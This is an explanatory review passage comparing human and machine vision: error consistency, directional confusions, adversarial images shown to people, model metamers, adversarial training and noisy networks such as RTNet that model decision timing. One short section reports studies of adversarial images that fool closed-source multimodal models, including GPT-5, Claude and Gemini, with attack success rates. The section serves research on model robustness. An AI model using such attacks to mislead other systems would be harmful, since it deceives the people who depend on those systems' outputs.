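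*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a more intuitive interpretation of error consistency. Suppose two observers are equally accurate, and one copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a certain share of pictures and answers independently on the rest. The error consistency then equals the share copied. In the example, copying on a quarter of pictures gives 25% + 75% × 68% = 76% agreement.

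On pictures with conflicting cues, Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331, while ResNet-50 and people averaged 0.068. CORnet-S, a network modeled on the primate visual system, scored no better with people, at 0.066, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 0.080. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.711 with each other, so they missed the same pictures more consistently than pairs of people did.

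In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches and silhouettes. They also collected new answers from people for the twelve distortions from 2018, because the earlier participants had each seen different pictures. In all, 90 people gave 85,120 answers. The best models now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. The table shows average results for six models.

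| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 (BiT-M version) | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL version) | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures paired with text from the web, had the highest error consistency with people of all 52 models. Noisy Student, which learned partly from another network's labels, was by far the most accurate, but its errors matched people's about as poorly as AlexNet's did.

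The averages combine two different patterns. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting cues), people were more accurate than the models, and the more accurate a model was, the more its errors resembled people's. On sketches, some models trained on very large collections shared more errors with people than with standard networks. On the other 12 sets, the errors of more accurate models were no more like people's.

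Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks share errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training pictures. To test this, they compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same pictures, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures. On line drawings, error consistency was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 but only 0.10 between the two ResNets. On sketches, the scores were 0.74 and 0.44. On silhouettes, they were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.67, so the training pictures probably aren't the whole explanation.

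### How far to trust the scores

None of these error consistency scores is very precise. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers and found that with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide. That is roughly the size of the gap the 2021 study found between people and machines. That study used between 160 and 640 pictures at each distortion strength. Averaging over many strengths and participants makes the final scores more reliable. Klein and colleagues confirmed that people were more consistent with one another than with any model.

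Most of the ranking of models is much less certain. When Klein and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors. The difference between 0.208 and 0.211 in the table, for instance, does not by itself show a real difference between models. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain, CLIP was first for error consistency, but any of the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%.

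Another weakness of error consistency is that a difference in accuracy limits the score, however many pictures are used. Suppose a model gets 90% of pictures right and a person gets 60%. Even if the person misses every picture that the model misses, they can agree on at most 70%. The agreement expected by chance is 58%, so their error consistency can't exceed 0.12 / 0.42, or about 0.29. If one observer makes no errors, the score is always 0.

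Error consistency can't go as high when two observers differ in accuracy, which biases comparisons between people and models. People usually have similar accuracies, so pairs of people can reach high scores more easily than a person and a model can. Noisy Student's low score may therefore come partly from its high accuracy. But differences in accuracy can't explain every low score. In the 2020 study, people got 75% of silhouettes right on average and networks got 54%, which would still allow an error consistency of up to 0.56.

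### The same wrong answer

Misclassification agreement uses the same formula but covers only the pictures that both observers got wrong. Agreement here means giving the same wrong answer, and the expected agreement depends on how often each observer gives each answer. If two observers misclassify the same 50 pictures and give the same wrong answer on 20, their observed agreement is 40%. If chance would produce 10%, their misclassification agreement is (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.33. When a network calls nearly everything a bottle, its matches with a person who also answers "bottle" add little to the score, because chance predicts those matches.

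Xu and colleagues used both measures to reanalyze most of the 2021 data. They first had to decide which distortions were comparable, because a setting for blur and a setting for noise are on unrelated scales. Their solution was to rank every condition by how much it lowered people's accuracy. They converted each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 100%, and calculated

(mean for distorted pictures − mean for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures.

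For undistorted pictures, the mean was 2.14 (about 89% correct) and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that leaves every participant at 50% correct has a mean of 0, so its difficulty score is −2.14 / 0.28, or about −7.6.

Xu and colleagues scored 65 conditions this way, with only four participants in each, so the score for any one condition is rough. A statistical model sorted the scores into four groups: pictures that people recognized about as well as undistorted ones, mild distortion, strong distortion, and distortion so extreme that people could only guess. Xu and colleagues left the last group out when they ranked the models.

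Under mild distortion, people tended to misidentify the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer, as if the distortion had made the object look like a specific different object. Under strong distortion, they agreed less, especially on the wrong answer. At very low contrast, for example, they still agreed closely about which pictures were unrecognizable but hardly at all about what to call them.

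The study compared 31 models from three families: convolutional networks; vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and use attention to combine them; and vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together. For each condition, the researchers averaged a model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average between people.

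| Distortion | Result |
|---|---|
| Mild | Vision-language models and convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers |
| Strong | Vision-language models and vision transformers were closer to people than convolutional networks |

The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for convolutional networks and vision transformers, but its rankings and statistical tests support the order in the table. Under strong blur and noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. To explain the convolutional networks' results, the researchers say that a mildly distorted picture still has both its texture and its shape, so an observer who uses one can reach the same answer as an observer who uses the other. The vision-language models agreed with people most steadily, but no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with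 each other.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a model's design. All the convolutional networks and most of the vision transformers were trained on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on far more images, paired with text. One of the nine models in the transformer group, EfficientNet, is a convolutional network. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, designs from 2021 and 2022, so the results may not hold for current multimodal models.

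### Confusions that go one way

Two observers can confuse the same categories but in different directions. One may often call a cat a dog but rarely call a dog a cat, while the other makes both mistakes equally often. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, measured these differences in the answers from 2018. If an observer calls 10% of cats dogs and 6% of dogs cats, the difference for that pair is 4 percentage points. The 16 categories form 120 pairs.

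People's confusions were uneven in 71% of pairs, but by only about 4 points on average. The networks' confusions were uneven in 54% of pairs, by an average of 14 points. The three categories most often chosen wrongly accounted for 63% of a network's errors, compared with 41% of people's. These categories varied with the distortion. ResNet-152 tended to answer "dog" under one distortion and "bottle," "chair" or "clock" under another.

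The gap between people and networks is better established for the size of the differences than for the number of uneven pairs. With more answers, more pairs show at least a slight difference. When the researchers reduced the combined human answers to the number that one person gives, the share of uneven pairs fell from 71% to about 33%. But every participant's average difference was between 2.4 and 4.3 points, well below the 12 to 15 points of the standard networks and most of those trained on distorted pictures.

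Some networks trained on a single distortion or on mixtures of noise had average differences of only 2.5 to 3 points. They were more accurate than people and had fewer pairs with uneven confusions. Training can therefore remove the strongest one-way confusions without reproducing the human pattern.

Caglar and colleagues also examined 15 newer models, including vision transformers and CLIP. In every family, the models' confusions were more one-sided than people's, even for the models with the most human-like error consistency and for a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because this comparison used about 77 answers per category for each model and about 308 for people. With few answers, a single mistake can make a pair of categories look one-sided.

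The researchers also argue that one-way confusions indicate how well a system generalizes. In the experimental data, differences in accuracy accounted for most of the link between the two, so the argument depends mainly on their simulations.

### Does more training make errors more human?

The strongest evidence that better training makes networks' errors more like people's comes from the 2021 study. Among its 52 models, those trained on larger datasets had significantly higher error consistency with people, and on five of the 17 image sets this consistency rose almost in step with accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the gap between networks and people was narrowing, at least in some cases.

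The number of pictures can't be the only cause. One version of ResNet-50 trained on about 700 times as many pictures as the standard one. Its accuracy was 12 points higher, but its error consistency was almost the same. CLIP and Noisy Student trained on collections of similar size but were near opposite ends of the ranking.

It is not clear what made CLIP different. Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this did not make the network more robust or more consistent with people. They also tested a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer, and its accuracy was poor on most distorted pictures. So neither better labels nor training with text seems to be enough, and combining them with a vision transformer may matter.

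The opposing view is that networks now match people in accuracy but still use a different strategy. Low error consistency on the 12 sets where models were more accurate than people is weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because the accuracy gap itself lowers the score. Klein and colleagues recommend using pictures that people get right half the time, which makes the score easier to interpret. But a model that gets 90% of such pictures right can't score above 0.2, even if it misses only pictures that people also miss.

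For very accurate models, the specific wrong answers they give are therefore more informative. Under mild distortion, several of the models in Xu and colleagues' study chose the same wrong answer as a person almost as often as another person did, which supports the claim that networks can err as people do. Under strong distortion, people agreed less with one another, and the models' errors also became less like people's, though the decline was smaller for vision transformers and vision-language models than for convolutional networks. Richer training probably brings some errors closer to people's, but a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how close they are.

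## Image changes designed to fool a network, shown to people

An adversarial image is a picture with a small change to its pixels, calculated to mislead a particular network as much as possible. The attacker chooses this change much as an attacker on memory chooses the most damaging bits to flip, whereas blur and random noise are not tailored to the network. In the best-known example, a change too small to store in an ordinary 8-bit image file makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. It is hard to imagine a person making that mistake, so adversarial images are a severe test of the claim that networks err as people do.

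### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a network scores a picture of 10,000 pixels by multiplying each pixel by a weight of +1 or −1 and adding up the products. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". If every pixel shifts by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, up for +1 and down for −1, each shift raises the score by 0.01, and the total rises by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If every pixel shifts by the same amount in a random direction, the shifts mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by only 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

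If the signs of the weights are random, a gray picture with every pixel at 0.5 typically scores about 50 above or below zero. Changing the score by 100 can easily reverse the answer, while changing it by 1 almost never does. With a million pixels, the same pixel shifts would change the score by 10,000 instead of 100, and by about 10 instead of 1.

Real networks are not this simple, but an attacker can still calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the output. The method is the same as in training, except that the attacker adjusts the pixels and leaves the weights fixed. The attacker changes the image in many small steps, keeping each pixel within a set limit of its original value. The studies below give this limit in brightness levels out of 256. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues mathematically that most convolutional networks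 are vulnerable to such attacks.

Nobody can do this calculation for a brain. But an image designed to fool one network often fools others that are built differently or trained on different pictures, so researchers have tested whether such images also fool people.

### A glimpse of an altered picture

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures to fool ten networks at once. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the picture as the eye does. The changes shifted pixel values by up to 32 levels, enough for people to see. The altered pictures fooled two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time. Flipping each change upside down before adding it affected fewer than 1.5% of these networks' answers, so the flipped version served as a control.

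The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of noise patterns, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more errors on the altered pictures than on the controls. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for the altered pictures than for those with the flipped changes.

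The changes might have caused errors by covering up important details. In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls, and Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden details may explain part of the effect. Hidden details can't easily explain another of Elsayed and colleagues' results. When people had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for pictures that showed neither, such as an airplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, they picked the intended animal more than half the time. Hiding parts of an airplane would not make it look more like a dog than a cat.

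Elsayed and colleagues used brief exposures partly because these leave the brain little time for feedback, which their networks lacked. They suggest that feedback may keep people from being fooled when they have more time to look. However, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) conclude in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* that people and networks already differ in the early stages, so feedback is probably not the whole explanation.

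### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess, with no time limit, how a machine had labeled each image. Many of the images were abstract patterns that a network confidently labeled as familiar objects. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than they would have by chance.

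The 88% figure greatly overstates the agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that a participant who matched the network on two of 48 images counted as agreeing with it. By this method, about 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing even if they had been blindfolded. The average participant matched the network on 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance. On handwritten digits altered to look like other digits, the average was 16%, compared with 11% by chance.

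Dujmović and colleagues then varied the wrong answers that people could choose from. With three random alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. With alternatives that also fit the image, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, a network labeled a bright orange curve as a volcano, and the alternatives that also fit included a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The network had over 99% confidence in its label, even though all of these were among its 1,000 options.

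The low score shows that a visible feature such as color let people rule out bad labels but not settle on the network's. People may still have seen something in common between the image and the network's label, because the researchers picked tempting competing labels by eye. For static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues made themselves, people did no better than chance.

Zhou and Firestone argue that a network can't distinguish between looking like something and appearing to actually be it. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, but a classifier has to pick a label. This is a fair objection to treating every strange label as a strange perception. It doesn't explain the network's high confidence, though, and Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda image.

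### Unlimited viewing and very small changes

Veerabadran and colleagues came closer to the panda example. They showed people two versions of the same picture side by side, changed by only 2 to 16 levels, and let them look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, a network classified one version as a cat and the other as a truck, although the original showed neither. Participants had to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others.

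With changes of just 2 levels, 52% of people's choices matched the prediction from the network's response. The experiment had 389 participants, enough to show that the difference from 50% was not luck. The bias grew with the size of the change. People gave different answers about the same pair of pictures when asked different questions, so they can't simply have been choosing the sharper or less distorted version.

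Given the same kind of choice, a network that was not used to design the changes picked the predicted version 85.3% of the time. If an observer follows the hidden change on some trials and guesses on the rest, picking the predicted version 52% of the time means following the change on 4% of trials, and 85.3% means following it on about 71%. The participants also rarely mislabeled the altered pictures when they saw them one at a time, even with changes of 16 levels.

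Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Dujmović and colleagues had earlier objected that the brief-exposure results, a drop of less than 10% in people's accuracy, are very different from a network's confident misclassification. Both can be right, because a forced choice between two nearly identical pictures reveals even a very weak influence. The 52% result is good evidence that the change affects human vision, but not that people share the network's error, because people who name the picture correctly have not made that error.

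### Images that match only for a network

An adversarial image looks unchanged to people but alters a network's response. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested the converse in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), using images that produce the same response in a network but may look different to people. Such images exist because a network discards information. For instance, if a unit subtracts one pixel from another, adding the same amount to both leaves its output unchanged.

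The researchers started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations in a chosen layer almost exactly matched those for a natural photograph. All later layers then matched too, so the network gave both images the same label. The researchers call the adjusted image a model metamer, after the term for physically different colors that look identical to people. Participants sorted the images into 16 categories.

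People recognized most metamers from early layers, which still resembled the photographs. Their recognition of metamers from late layers fell nearly to chance for all ten standard networks in the main tests, and many of these images looked like noise. Two networks that recognize spoken words gave similar results with sound. Training on repainted photographs, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier for people to recognize.

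Other networks usually couldn't recognize a standard network's late-layer metamers either, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, finding that people more easily recognize images matched across several networks at once.

The test can show that a network ignores something people need to recognize an object. People might also have metamers of their own that would look like noise to everyone else. The test can't rule this out, because making such a metamer would require measuring and matching all the activity in someone's brain. Passing the test would prove little, since a system that only copied its input would pass.

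### Training against adversarial images

The main defense is adversarial training. At each training step, the software searches for the most harmful change to a picture within a set limit, then updates the weights so that the network gives the altered picture the correct label.

The example with 10,000 pixels suggests how this can help. Suppose a second network uses only 100 of the pixels, with weights of +10 or −10. Random shifts of 0.01 change its score by about 1, as before, but the worst possible shifts change it by 100 × 10 × 0.01 = 10 instead of 100. Relying on fewer, stronger signals makes this network ten times as resistant to an attacker, but losing any one input changes its score ten times as much. Under El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bounds, a network tolerates broken units better when its work is spread over many small weights, so a network that tolerates them well may be easy to fool.

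Even the best networks of this type still misclassify many attacked pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong ones for ImageNet photographs. The best gets 79.7% of unaltered pictures right and 62.3% under a standard set of attacks that change pixels by up to 4 levels, and the weakest gets 71.0% and 42.2%. Veerabadran and colleagues' two ordinary networks got over 86% of unaltered pictures right, so the protection probably reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures somewhat.

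A network may never be able to get every attacked picture right, because some attacks change what a picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that got 74% of attacked pictures right on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. From a small test, they estimated that people would get about 90% right, since roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer fit their original labels. They also estimated that matching people by scaling up existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 processors.

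Attackers can also fool large multimodal models, even without access to their weights. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered image of a panda as a dog. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time on average.

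Such rates depend heavily on what counts as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the model's description very closely matched the intended false one. By that standard, its attack on slightly older models succeeded 3.3% to 15% of the time. Letting the models reason before answering made little difference.

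People often fail to notice image changes designed to fool a network. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants who were looking for altered pictures flagged 42% of those with changes of up to 16 levels and 27.4% of those with changes of up to 8. They did not have to say what the pictures showed, so the study does not show whether the changes mislead people.

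### Does the training make errors more human?

The strongest evidence that image changes designed to fool a network can also fool people comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They designed changes to fool either an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one, then showed people the pictures for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Changes designed on the ordinary network had almost no effect. Equally large changes designed on the adversarially trained network stopped people from choosing the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

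This effect is much larger than a 2-point bias, and it hardly varied for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. But the image changes were also larger: spread evenly, they would alter each pixel value by about 20 levels, or 8% of its range. If a change makes most people see a bird, the picture may really have become one of a bird, and "bird" would then be a correct answer. Either way, the robust network was sensitive to changes that also affect people, although people needed changes about twice as large to be equally affected.

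Evidence from brain scans supports the same conclusion. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) studied robust and standard networks fitted to scans from areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Image changes too small for people to notice revealed brain-like patterns of response only in the robust networks. The study did not scan people while they viewed the altered pictures, so it can't show that their brains would respond as the networks predict.

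Adversarial training also made Feather and colleagues' metamers easier for people to recognize, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, metamers from late layers were harder to recognize than natural pictures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers.

Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that one robust network confidently put in one category, such as lion, and another put in a different one, such as race car. This avoids a weakness of the noise-like images, which contain no object for a network to label. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels, with ten people judging each picture.

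On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each of the four networks matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The design guarantees an average of 50%, because a person who disagrees with one network in a pair always agrees with the other. The average therefore doesn't show how human-like the networks are, but a network with human-like categories would have matched people clearly more often than the others, and none did.

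A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The comparison still favored people, because the researchers had chosen the pictures to make networks disagree, and nobody can design pictures in the same way to make two particular people disagree. But the more robust of the 17 networks agreed with people no better than the less robust ones.

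Reznik and colleagues didn't test ordinary networks, so their study shows that adversarial training isn't enough, but not how much it helps. In its review of earlier work, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* likewise notes that robust networks still differ from people in their patterns of error. Adversarial training seems to make networks respond to more of the features people use without making them draw category boundaries where people do.

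*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* reports that networks became harder to fool when they were trained to match activity in the human visual system as well as to label pictures. The benefit was greater when the activity came from later stages of visual processing.

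## Networks with built-in noise and the speed, accuracy and confidence of human decisions

A person who sees the same picture twice may give two different answers and take longer over one than the other. An ordinary image classifier repeats the same arithmetic, so it normally gives the same answer both times, and it spends as much computation on an easy picture as on a hard one. In *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) showed 60 participants 480 noisy pictures of handwritten digits, twice each. On average, participants changed their answer on 36% of the pictures. The researchers also built RTNet, a network with deliberately noisy weights, to imitate how people decide.

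### How RTNet reaches a decision

During training, RTNet learns an average and a standard deviation for each weight, which describe a range of plausible values, instead of the single number an ordinary network learns. To classify a picture of a digit, it draws a random value for every weight from these ranges and runs the picture through the network, which produces some evidence for each possible digit. It then draws new weights, runs the same picture again and adds the new evidence to the old.

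When the total for any digit reaches a threshold, RTNet gives that digit as its answer. Its response time is the number of runs, and its confidence is the gap between the highest total and the second highest. Psychologists call this process evidence accumulation and have long used it to explain human decisions, but their traditional models can't process images, so they can't predict which pictures people will find hard.

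The table shows an invented example in which the picture is a 3 that looks a little like a 5.

| Run | New evidence for 3 | New evidence for 5 | New evidence for 8 | Total for 3 | Total for 5 | Total for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
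| 5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

With a threshold of 3, the network wrongly answers 5 after two runs, with a confidence of 1.2. With a threshold of 6, it correctly answers 3 after five runs, with a confidence of 1.4. In this speed-accuracy trade-off, a higher threshold makes decisions slower but gives early random errors more time to average out.

Suppose the correct digit gains an average lead of d over its closest rival in each run, and this gain varies randomly with standard deviation s. After n runs, the total lead averages nd, but its standard deviation is only s√n. If d is 0.3 and s is 0.6, the wrong digit is ahead 31% of the time after one run, 16% after four and 2% after 16. If the evidence favors the wrong digit on average, more runs make an error more likely.

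### Sixty people and sixty networks

Participants saw each digit for 0.3 seconds, chose an answer from 1 to 8 and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Half the pictures had more noise than the others. The experimenters asked for fast answers in some blocks of trials and accurate ones in the rest.

The researchers trained 60 copies of RTNet from different starting points. They then adjusted the thresholds and the noise in the pictures until the networks were about as accurate as people, so the similar accuracy is not a finding. They did not fit the networks to people's response times or confidence. The best thresholds were 3 for fast answers and 6 for accurate ones. RTNet needed 6.5 runs per decision on average, with a range of 1 to 35. The higher threshold raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point, perhaps because its average evidence favored the wrong answer or was nearly tied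 on many of the pictures it missed.

The study compared RTNet with three networks that have no built-in noise. MSDNet is an early-exit network, which can answer after any layer and stops once one answer is probable enough. BLNet is recurrent, so its layers also receive their own earlier outputs. CNet is a cascaded network, whose later layers start processing partial results from earlier ones.

RTNet changed its answer on 20% of the pictures, and the other three networks never did. Only RTNet has noise, so that difference was certain in advance. A more informative result is that RTNet, like people, changed its answers more often on hard pictures and under time pressure. It also took longer on hard pictures and when it made errors. Only 23 of the 60 copies of CNet took longer on hard pictures. Unlike people, MSDNet was faster when it was wrong than when it was right, because most of its errors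 came from early layers.

Predicting which individual pictures people find difficult is a harder test. The table shows the correlation between each network's results and a participant's for individual pictures, as a percentage of that participant's correlation with the rest of the group.

| Network | Accuracy | Response time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTNet | 62.5% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| BLNet | 0% | 64.4% | 54.1% |
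| MSDNet | 16.1% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| CNet | 16.1% | 20.3% | 40.5% |

These figures combine easy and hard pictures, so a network scores well partly by being slower and less accurate on the noisier ones. Among pictures with the same noise level and instructions, RTNet still predicted response times better than the other three, but it predicted confidence no better than BLNet or MSDNet.

RTNet also predicted the group's response times better than any single participant did. The comparison gave RTNet an advantage, because its predictions were probably averaged over 60 copies, and an average is much less noisy than one person's data.

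### What confidence is based on

In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested seven rules for turning RTNet's evidence into confidence. They used the same participants and 60 trained networks as the first study, so their study doesn't independently confirm it. For each person, they fitted three cut-off points that converted the network's confidence into a rating from 1 to 4.

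The rule that bases confidence on the gap between the top two totals fit people's ratings best. On average, it was 337 times as likely as the next best rule, which compares the probability of the chosen digit with the average probability of the others. The table shows average confidence ratings from people and from RTNet with the gap rule.

| Answer | People | RTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy picture | 3.66 | 3.62 |
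| Correct, hard picture | 3.39 | 3.46 |
| Wrong, hard picture | 2.74 | 2.96 |
| Wrong, easy picture | 2.68 | 2.82 |

When pictures are easier, confidence is higher for correct answers but lower for wrong ones. In RTNet, this is probably because an easy picture provides a lot of evidence for the correct digit, so a wrong digit can win only narrowly.

RTNet did not reproduce the effect of the instructions on confidence. People were about equally confident whether they aimed for speed (3.31) or accuracy (3.33), while RTNet's confidence rose from 3.16 to 3.58. Shekhar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the experiment, in which the instructions barely changed people's accuracy, and cite earlier studies in which people's confidence rose.

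They also conclude that people don't base confidence only on the evidence for the answer they chose, because this rule fit much worse than the gap rule. But RTNet stops as soon as one total reaches the threshold, so the winning total is always close to the threshold and depends little on how hard the picture was. The rule might fit better in a network that stops differently.

Another conclusion is that people use raw evidence rather than probabilities, but the two papers describe RTNet's evidence differently. According to the 2024 paper, the evidence from each run is a set of shares that add up to 1. A decision with a threshold of 3 would then need at least three runs, but the paper reports decisions after one run. According to the 2025 paper, the network adds up raw outputs, which can exceed 1, so this description is more plausible.

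### Human-like timing without noisy weights

Early-exit networks were an earlier candidate. In *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues, 2020), such a network and a person gained accuracy at similar rates when they had more time, but the network's pictures needed noise about 12 times as strong to bring its accuracy down to the person's. The researchers matched the network's computation to human time by eye. They tested five people but used only one in this comparison, the only one who knew the experiment's purpose.

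Subramanian, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, ran a much larger test, with 148 people and photographs in 16 categories. Participants had to answer at a beep 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after the picture appeared. Cascaded networks came closest to the human results and a recurrent network did worst. With strong noise or blur, the cascaded networks' best accuracy fell to as little as 20% of what people achieved on clear pictures without a time limit, while people's best accuracy never fell below 40% of that level.

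The cascaded networks improved gradually partly because their training allowed larger errors in early answers. A version with the same training but no cascade did about as well, which suggests that the training mattered more than the cascade.

These rankings are nearly the reverse of those in the RTNet study, where the same recurrent design predicted response times much better than the cascaded one. Subramanian and colleagues did not test RTNet. The studies probably disagree partly because the beep set the response time in Subramanian and colleagues' experiment, so the networks didn't need a rule for when to stop. A network may improve with time as people do and still stop at the wrong moments. The two studies also used very different pictures.

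Two other groups used recurrent networks. Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, calculated a response time from how evidence builds up in a network. This response time followed human patterns in four visual tasks. Rafiei and colleagues note that these networks always give the same answer to the same picture, so human-like average times don't require noise. Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *RTify*, trained a network so that its number of steps matched human response times, which makes a good match less surprising than it would be for a network that had never used human data.

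In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained a recurrent network without human data and penalized it for relying on later steps. The network learned to use more steps for pictures that were ambiguous or partly hidden. Its time per picture correlated with people's at 0.299, or 0.258 after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of the pictures. The correlation is modest, but it suggests that penalizing later steps can produce some human-like timing. The network also had random noise in its activations, so the result doesn't show what effect the penalty would have without noise.

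In *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025) put the noise in the signals instead of the weights. Each picture of a digit sets the firing rates of 128 simulated neurons, which send pulses at random times. A second network calculates the probability of each digit from the pulses so far, and the model answers once its uncertainty falls below a limit.

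This model gives variable answers, has a long tail of slow responses and becomes more accurate when the limit is stricter. Its response times also grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, as people's do. But Johnson and colleagues compared the model only with general trends in human behavior, so their study can't show whether it matches people as closely as RTNet does.

### Noise, accumulation or the stopping rule

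In the invented example, the evidence over five runs averages 1.28 per run for the digit 3 and 1.00 for the digit 5. If every run produced these averages, the network would answer 3 after three runs with a threshold of 3, and after five runs with a threshold of 6. The higher threshold would slow the decision without ever changing the answer.

Without noise, a network like RTNet would therefore never change its answer or gain accuracy by waiting, but it would still decide more slowly on hard pictures, because weak evidence takes longer to reach the threshold. The other networks, which have no noise, gain accuracy because their later steps process the picture further instead of repeating the same calculation with new weights.

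A model can accumulate noisy evidence and still not match the timing of human decisions. In *Distributional signatures of computation*, Van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026) compared one person with three models at finding a tiny face in images of up to 320,000 black and white pixels. All three models accumulated noisy evidence, and their average search times grew roughly in proportion to image size, as the person's did. But the spread of times differed. A model that looked at random places had too few fast responses, while a spiking network that examined one patch at a time came closest to the person. The comparison is weakened by having only one participant, and because the spiking network checked each find against the face's true location, which a person can't do.

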